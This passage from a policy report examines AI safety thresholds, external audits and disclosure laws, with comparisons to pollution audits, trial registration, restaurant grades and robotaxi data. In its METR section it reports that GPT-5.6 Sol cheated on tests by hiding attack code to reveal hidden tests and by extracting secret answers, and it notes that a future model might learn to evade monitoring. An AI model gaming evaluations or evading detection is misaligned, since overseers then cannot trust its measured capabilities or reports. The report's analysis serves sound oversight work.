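The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 in terms of helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the process. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts. A model that saves a biologist meaningful time is closer to the old definition than to the new one. Anthropic disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all its models, which lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes to its policy.

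The table compares the main steps in the two decisions.

| Step | GPT-6 Astra, cyber | Claude Opus 5.5, CB-2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | Two conditions, in words | One condition, in words | Judgement |
| Run automated tests | 100% on ExploitBench, then a newer test with 20 flaws | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1, which had passed the numerical benchmarks | Numbers |
| Consult experts | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Weaknesses similar to those that experts found in Mythos 5.1 | Mostly judgement |
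| Decide if the model crossed | Yes | No | Judgement |
| Decide if safeguards suffice | Refusal and misbehaviour rates, with no published minimum | The same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1 | Judgement, informed by numbers |

Publishing the numbers is still useful because it limits what a company can plausibly claim. Anthropic would have found it hard to argue that Mythos 5.1 had no relevant skill after it beat 75% of the human participants. But outsiders can't recompute the company's decision the way they can with San Francisco's gates.

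### One set of test runs, three results

Even a number can depend on a judgement that the reader doesn't see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating.

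METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid attack code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted secret source code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
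|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three, and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is below 16 hours by the first method and above it by the other two. By discarding attempts, METR also lost all its data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why its estimate by that method has such a wide interval.

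If a gate required stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of these rules but not the third. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the results could make its model look weaker to a regulator or stronger to a customer.

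METR's standard rule makes sense for customers, who want a model to do the work as instructed, but it may be the less cautious choice at a safety gate. A model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out, and breaking into a test environment is itself a skill that a cyber gate should detect. A regulator could reasonably use a stricter rule or require all three results. Either way, it should publish the rule before the tests.

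METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. To reach that conclusion, it still needed other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### What outside evaluators may see

For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that its own conclusions did not change. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public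 information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the monitoring would probably also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders cannot determine whether this has happened with the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

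The outside check on Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR (2026) had access to the model through an interface for ten business days and used five tasks to assess whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. METR wrote that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators. The system card accurately describes the outside findings as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research, which is a much weaker claim than saying they verified it.

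An outsider would find the AI research threshold particularly hard to verify. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress. For the second condition, it looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. Frontier AI thresholds rarely rely so heavily on a number. Anthropic publishes the threshold and its conclusion about whether its models have crossed it, but it has redacted many of the internal measures behind that conclusion from its public risk report. It has also stopped using many of its automated tests of research skill, because recent models beat the best human scores on them.

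Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 seem to reach AAL-1 at most.

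At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risk across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want this soon for the developers closest to the state of the art. Auditors at this level might compare Anthropic's redacted measures with its published conclusion, or check whether OpenAI protects its internal systems from models it is still training.

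Auditors would take even less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4. At AAL-4, they could rule out that a company had significantly deceived them. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and pilot projects to change that.

Labels like these would make it harder for a company to present ten days of testing as a full inspection. The paper also proposes that an audit's findings should state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change, so that a report on last month's software isn't taken to describe the current version. Companies could keep sensitive details out of the public report while giving the full version to their boards and sometimes to regulators. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the proposal,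 but no one has yet tested whether audits at the higher levels catch more problems.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has argued for narrower third-party assessments. A virologist can test one claim about a model without reading the company's board papers, so fewer people handle its secrets. Qualified assessors are also scarce, and a narrow assessment can finish before a release. But the company decides which claims the assessor tests. Both decisions described above depended on a judgement about the evidence as a whole, which no narrow test would examine. Narrow assessments are useful for checking the numbers, but someone with wider access has to check the conclusions the company drew from them.

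### How researchers score developers' disclosures

The best-known attempt to compare AI companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers led by a Stanford University group first published in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models after release.

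The drop somewhat overstates the decline, because the 2025 edition added companies and introduced new indicators. The index also covers more than safety gates, so a company can earn points for describing its training data without publishing the score at which it would withhold a model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publish the most detailed safety frameworks, scored in the middle. For an outsider checking a particular release, it is useful to know whether the company published the threshold, the scoring rule and the results in time to matter.

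### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the unredacted text for five years. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

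SB 53 sets no capability thresholds and does not require an independent audit, so a developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. Its main effect on safety gates is to make some promises binding, because a company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

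This may explain why Anthropic has two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary safety framework, while its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets legal duties, including those in California and the EU. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 against both. If a company breaks a commitment that appears only in its voluntary document, it may not have violated the framework that the law enforces.

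The EU goes further on outside checks. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on its risks. They must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless they have searched and found none or the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

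The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. California allows 15 days for reporting, and a developer that discovers a dangerous failure might release another model in that time.

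Two California bills cover the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about their conduct. Enrolment would help the public identify auditors, but it wouldn't create work for them unless another law required an audit. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a reason to seek audits, which AV STEP did not, but also a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

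### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitment to an external auditor goes beyond SB 53. Its value will depend on who chooses the auditors, what criteria they use, and whether the public can read their findings.

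Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Unlike METR, which had ten days with an interface, an embedded evaluator could see which tests the staff ran and dropped, whether the scoring rule changed after the results came in, and how the company treated dissent about whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the evaluator would also work every day among the people being assessed, who might become friends or future employers.

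Both commitments are voluntary, and a company can withdraw its commitment when a competitor pulls ahead. But any of these companies that must comply with SB 53 can easily make its commitment binding by writing the auditor or the embedded evaluators into the framework that California requires it to follow, at least until it publishes a revised framework.

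## Experiments and surveys on auditors and disclosure

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House commits them to external auditors. The most direct test of whether auditors help would be to assign them to some companies at random and compare the safety of those companies' systems with the others'. Six companies are too few for this. If auditors made no difference, three audited companies would still have the three best records in about one of every 20 such experiments, so even the clearest possible result would be doubtful. The experiment would be no easier with driverless cars, since Waymo was the only company licensed to sell driverless rides in San Francisco when the city drew up its framework.

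Researchers can run better tests when they have hundreds or thousands of firms to compare. They have studied factory pollution, car inspections, heart drugs and restaurant kitchens, each of which resembles a safety gate in some ways but not others.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

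Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories around the state's two largest cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed scheme with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
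- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

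The other factories kept the old scheme. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors were probably not taking the readings at all.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of the factories in the old scheme. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. A report just under the limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard.

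Under the reformed scheme, false passes fell by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of factories in the narrow band for particles when the true figure was about 14%. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported higher pollution where the factory did not choose or pay them. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms volunteering for the reform.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both schemes. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed scheme. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what factories did only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer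 than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

This is a problem for California, where the DMV's rules set no maximum rate for injuries or stalled cars. An honest auditor might find that a fleet stalls twice as often as its rivals, but the company would have little reason to act unless it expected the DMV to withhold its next permit.

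Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. One clue is that reported pollution under the reformed scheme rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work even if someone occasionally checks the readings. AV STEP, NHTSA's abandoned scheme, would have required companies to disclose what they paid their assessors, which is much weaker than any of the four changes in Gujarat.

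The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

The conflict of interest carries over most clearly to a safety gate, because a carmaker seeking EU approval usually chooses and pays its testing organisation, just as the factories chose and paid their auditors. Back-checks are harder to do for cars. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but a near miss happens only once, so a second auditor would have to classify the same recorded events without knowing the first auditor's answers. Frontier AI is closer to the Gujarat case in this respect, because a second evaluator can rerun a test on the same version of a model.

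A 20% chance of a back-check may also be too low at a gate. An auditor who falsified results for ten factories, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, had an 89% chance of at least one being rechecked. An auditor who makes one large decision a year would have an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck. A regulator would do better to recheck part of every gate audit.

The supply of auditors also differs. The Gujarat scheme had plenty of audit firms to assign, with 42 in its first year and 34 in its second. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where learning about a client is expensive.

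About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the reform did not change this much. A gate has a clear advantage here, because the regulator can refuse to let a company advance until the audit arrives.

Outsiders could also use the researchers' method of looking for results that pile up just below a limit. If a company's published list of unplanned stops showed hundreds lasting just under two minutes and hardly any lasting slightly longer, readers would know that the two-minute limit was influencing its staff. They would still need an auditor to tell whether the staff were moving cars sooner or recording the wrong times.

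### When auditors compete for customers

The Gujarat experiment replaced a market for auditors but did not vary how competitive that market was. Evidence on competition comes from New York State, where private garages carry out compulsory car emissions tests. Dranove and Jin's review mentioned that garages may attract business by being lenient, and *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on 28 million inspections at 11,423 garages.

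Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Because the state restricts the price of a test, a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but an easy pass can win their loyalty and thousands of dollars a year in repairs. Each additional rival, up to about the sixth, increased leniency. Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones, and less at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave.

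This was not an experiment, and garages may be denser in places where people drive cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues argue that differences between vehicles are very unlikely to explain the result. Their best evidence is that competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results are easiest to manipulate. Inspectors measured tailpipe exhaust for cars built before 1996 and could cheat by testing a cleaner car instead. For newer cars, they read fault codes from the car's computer, which are harder to manipulate. If cleaner cars were the only reason for the higher pass rates, it would be odd for the increase to depend on how easy it is to cheat.

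The New York results suggest that a choice of auditors lowers standards when the auditor's customer wants a pass, even though a choice of suppliers often raises standards in other markets. California's SB 813 would have created this kind of market for certifying AI models. Nearly all the certifiers would have been newcomers with few clients, and New York's garages were most lenient when they were in that position.

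An AI auditor could face more pressure to pass its clients than a garage that tests cars for smog. A garage has many customers and can do without one, but an auditor of frontier models might have three clients and could have to dismiss staff if it lost one. On the other hand, investigators of a serious AI failure would certainly ask who had audited the model, whereas nobody traces smog back to the garage that passed a particular car. The threat of investigation helps only if the failure happens and people notice it.

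New York's change of test technology also suggests a partial remedy, in which machines record results in a form that inspectors cannot easily alter. This would help with stop durations and mileage, but much less with a decision such as whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace a world-leading specialist, which depended mainly on expert judgement.

### Choosing the metric before the results

Medicine has the longest experience of making people state in advance what they will measure. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, cholesterol and hospital stays. If researchers can choose the most important measure after seeing the results, a useless drug can look useful. At the usual standard of statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit on a single measure, but a 22% chance of showing a benefit on at least one of ten independent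 measures.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two did. Researchers running the later trials had to register them on a public website and declare the main outcome in advance.

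In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant improvement in a measure related to heart disease other than the main outcome. If they had been free to call that measure the main outcome, the success rate might have looked much as it did before registration.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. None of the earlier trials was in the registry before publication and all the later ones were, so the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. They checked some other explanations. About the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, and industry involvement, which would be expected to produce more favourable results, was common in the later trials. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute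 had become more closely involved in running the trials. The fall is so large that registration probably accounts for some of it, though nobody can say how much.

The same problem can arise at a safety gate because the choice of scoring rule can decide the result, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could register the rule and threshold in advance, as drug researchers register a trial's main outcome.

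Trials differ from AI safety gates in two ways. First, a large trial usually runs once, while an AI developer can test a model, change it and test it again many times in a month. The register would have to include every attempt, because registering only the final one would hide the failures. Second, the trials looked for a benefit, while a gate should catch danger, including danger that nobody thought to name in advance. Registration should therefore limit the reasons a company can give for advancing, but never its reasons for stopping. If a developer registered a cyber test and then discovered by accident that its model was deceiving its testers, it would have to take the deception into account.

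Registration also doesn't prevent anyone from emphasising a different outcome in the published paper. It creates a dated record, which somebody has to compare with the paper. The same is true of safety frameworks. Readers could notice that Anthropic had reworded its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons because they could compare the old wording with the new.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large medical trials, of which 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller ones that came before them. Similarly, early records at a safety gate are likely to make companies' fleets look safer than they are, because some fleets pass by luck when the sample is small.

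### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998 and giving them cards that showed the grade. Some of its cities soon required restaurants to display the cards, while others at first left display voluntary. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that the cards raised inspection scores, made diners' choices more sensitive to hygiene, and reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% compared with the rest of California.

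Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the third finding, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified. Ho and colleagues began to doubt the finding while planning a randomised trial of grading around Seattle. Even if grades did reduce hospital admissions by 20%, admissions varied so much by chance that the effect would have been hard to detect in the trial.

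More years of hospital data, along with records of the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law, showed that Southern California had a severe salmonella outbreak. It was traced mainly to contaminated eggs and peaked in the years just before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. The original study began in 1995, so it missed the rise and credited the grades with a fall that was also happening in neighbouring counties. The clearest example is Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

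| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as though the rest of Southern California had also introduced grades in 1998, which it had not. The model still estimated that grades had cut foodborne hospital admissions there by about a quarter, much the same as in Los Angeles. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours and corrected an error in how the model handled trends over time.

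In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. The critics' further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argued that adding just two earlier years of data removes any evidence of an effect.

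The critics have the stronger argument. If Los Angeles's grades had caused the improvement in neighbouring counties, they would have had to reduce salmonella by 41% in Orange County in 1998 but by only 20% in Los Angeles itself. Illness was also falling in both counties before the grades were introduced. Grading may still have prevented some illness, but too little to detect in these data.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the evidence that inspection scores rose still stands. If scores rose while illness did not fall measurably, restaurants may have improved only on what inspectors check, as Goodhart's law predicts. Or food safety may have improved by too little to show up in hospital data. A regulator that publishes the number of two-minute stops should expect the same ambiguity, and should also track something the company isn't trying to improve, such as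 complaints from bus drivers or firefighters.

The dispute also shows that a single event can easily distort a before-and-after comparison of rare harms. In 2014 one salmonella outbreak hospitalized about 190 Californians, close to a fifth of the state's usual yearly total for foodborne illness. If San Francisco had begun publishing stoppages the month after its power cut, the count of stalled Waymo cars would have fallen sharply and publication would have looked like a success. A fair test would compare San Francisco with a city where the same company operates but where there was no power cut and the rules did not change.

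A restaurant grade differs from a gate metric mainly in that customers can act on it. Someone who sees a C in the window can eat elsewhere, but a cyclist can't choose which company's robotaxi is behind her. Most of the benefit of publishing a fleet's injury rate would therefore have to come through regulators, insurers and city officials, who can respond on her behalf. Even where people can choose, the effects of disclosure vary. Studies summarised by Ho and colleagues found that nursing-home report cards steered patients to better homes only very slightly, and that the effect of school grades on house prices faded over time.

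### When publication is optional

Maricopa County, Arizona, made its restaurant grades voluntary in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted their grades online after only 58% of later inspections. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as economic theory would suggest. But among those that earned an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones.

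Bederson and colleagues think that some of the best restaurants stayed silent about their hygiene as a sign of confidence. A diner who assumed that every silent restaurant was dirty would therefore have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

Something similar could happen if robotaxi companies could choose whether to publish their gate metrics. A company with a strong reputation might see no need to publish, which would let a company with poor results stay silent without standing out. The researchers in Arizona could discover this because the county had inspected every restaurant and kept the results. Outsiders might never see the metrics of robotaxi companies that stayed silent, so they could not tell which ones were hiding poor results. This is a good practical reason to require every company, including trusted ones, to publish the same metrics.

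### What stated trust can and cannot show

Polls can show whether the public supports independent audits, and a regulator may need that support to introduce them, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the audits work. A pollster could have accurately described Gujarat's old scheme as a system of certified independent auditors set up by the High Court. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Many people would probably have said they trusted this scheme, even though more than a quarter of its readings were false passes.

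People with direct experience of the audits already knew about the problem. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and industry had gone to court to have them abolished, complaining that the regulator did not follow up the reports. This is a reason to ask experts and practitioners as well as the public. But it took back-checks and random assignment to show how many reports were false and which reform would reduce them.

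The wording of a survey question also matters. If a survey asks "Would you trust a driverless car more if an independent body had audited it?", respondents have to imagine the auditor for themselves. One may picture a government inspector with access to every log, and another a consultant hired by the company. A high percentage of yes answers would not show a regulator which kind of auditor the public had approved.

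Saying that one trusts a system is also different from relying on it. A person may tell a pollster that audits matter and then take whichever robotaxi arrives first. The finding that diners in Los Angeles changed where they ate in response to restaurant grades is therefore better evidence that grades influence behaviour than favourable opinions about them would be. But it shows only that people reacted to the grades, and a grade can attract customers whether or not the kitchen is safer.

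A more informative survey would describe the same driverless car to everyone but vary the audit at random. Some people would read that the company had chosen and paid its auditor, and others that a regulator had assigned one and rechecked part of the work. If both groups were equally willing to ride in the car, companies would face little public pressure to choose the stricter arrangement, so a regulator that wanted it would have to require it.

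## What outsiders have learned from published safety data

Driverless fleets have no inspectors like those who check restaurants in Arizona, so outsiders rely on what companies file with regulators or choose to publish. Outsiders have worked longest with California's annual disengagement reports, which Claims Journal (2020) described as the only standardised public measure of self-driving technology in the United States.

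### Ranking companies by disengagements

The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 seem to rank three companies clearly. Consumer Watchdog (2026), an advocacy group, took the mileage and disengagement counts below from the DMV's data. The last column converts them to the unit that San Francisco's framework uses.

| | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 100 million miles |
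|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | about 1,650 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | about 5,200 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | about 155,000 |
| San Francisco's limit for the driverless pilot | | | 200 | 500,000 |

These three companies drove about half of all the test miles in California that year.

Consumer Watchdog called Nuro's results unsuccessful and its partner Uber's plans for a robotaxi service reckless. Yet Nuro, the weakest of the three companies, has a rate less than a third of San Francisco's limit, so the limit does little to distinguish them. Nuro would more likely fail that gate on experience, because the framework requires 2 million miles with a safety driver and the company's test miles for 2024 and 2025 total only 368,000.

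Zoox's disengagement rate is lower than Waymo's, and the gap is too large to be chance. With 20 disengagements, Zoox's underlying rate is plausibly between one per 39,000 miles and one per 99,000, and Waymo's is plausibly between one per 17,000 and one per 22,000. But the gap may come from how the companies test and count. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the companies' reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

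Companies had to report a disengagement when the technology failed, or when safe operation required the driver to take "immediate" control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), a paper on sharing autonomous vehicle data, points out that the state never defined "immediate" or "safe operation". Suppose two companies run identical software that makes 20 dangerous mistakes and 180 harmless hesitations in 100,000 miles. The first may report a disengagement every 500 miles because it tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while the second may report one every 5,000 miles because it tells them to wait for clear danger.

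Companies also choose where they test. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the fields in California's files, which include the type of road for each disengagement. But according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the files do not record how many miles the cars drove on each type of road. An outsider can therefore count a company's freeway disengagements but cannot calculate its rate per freeway mile. The files also leave out Waymo's commercial miles, and the test miles they do include may involve more unfamiliar streets and unfinished software.

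Comparing a company with its own past is not much more reliable than comparing it with other companies. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. In 2019, the lowest rate at any company was 76 disengagements per million miles, and Zoox's 2025 rate was about 16 per million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists changing technology and reporting practices among the reasons to doubt such comparisons, even though a limit on disengagements might at first seem feasible.

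The reports were more useful for learning what kinds of things went wrong, since each includes a short description. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* applies machine learning to 6,584 reports from 21 manufacturers. But the company's description seldom reveals the underlying fault, which an outsider could find only with access to the test logs.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general mistake in judging AI systems. Regulators collect data to monitor each company, and others then use it to rank companies. Anyone ranking them would have to show that the companies counted the same events, over comparable exposure, in similar conditions.

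### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Companies have less discretion over what counts as an injury crash than over what counts as a disengagement. Waymo publishes its crashes, its driverless mileage and a comparison with human drivers online. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, by Kusano and other Waymo researchers, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. It found that Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

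The website applies the same method to newer data, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA in which anyone, inside or outside its car, was reportedly injured. For human drivers, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police.

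Both sides of the comparison count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but since most crashes involve more than one vehicle, 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look about 75% worse than it should.

By Waymo's method, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The method raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

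Waymo doesn't publish a separate fatality rate because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. If nobody has died, its fleet needs 225 million miles to beat San Francisco's fatality threshold, and it has already passed that. With one death, whoever caused it, the fleet would need about 357 million. Waymo's website combines deaths and serious injuries in one category, so an outsider would have to search the crash reports for deaths to do this test.

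Waymo also keeps a dated log of its changes. In June 2025, the company refocused the website on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). Outsiders can still look for less flattering figures because Waymo offers rates for minor crashes as downloads, and they can compare the old files with the new ones.

### What independent researchers confirmed

The best outside check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage figures but classified the crashes themselves.

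Three researchers began with 1,692 records in NHTSA's crash table for July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of these because, for example, a person was driving or the car had run over debris. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. They kept 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo's driverless cars.

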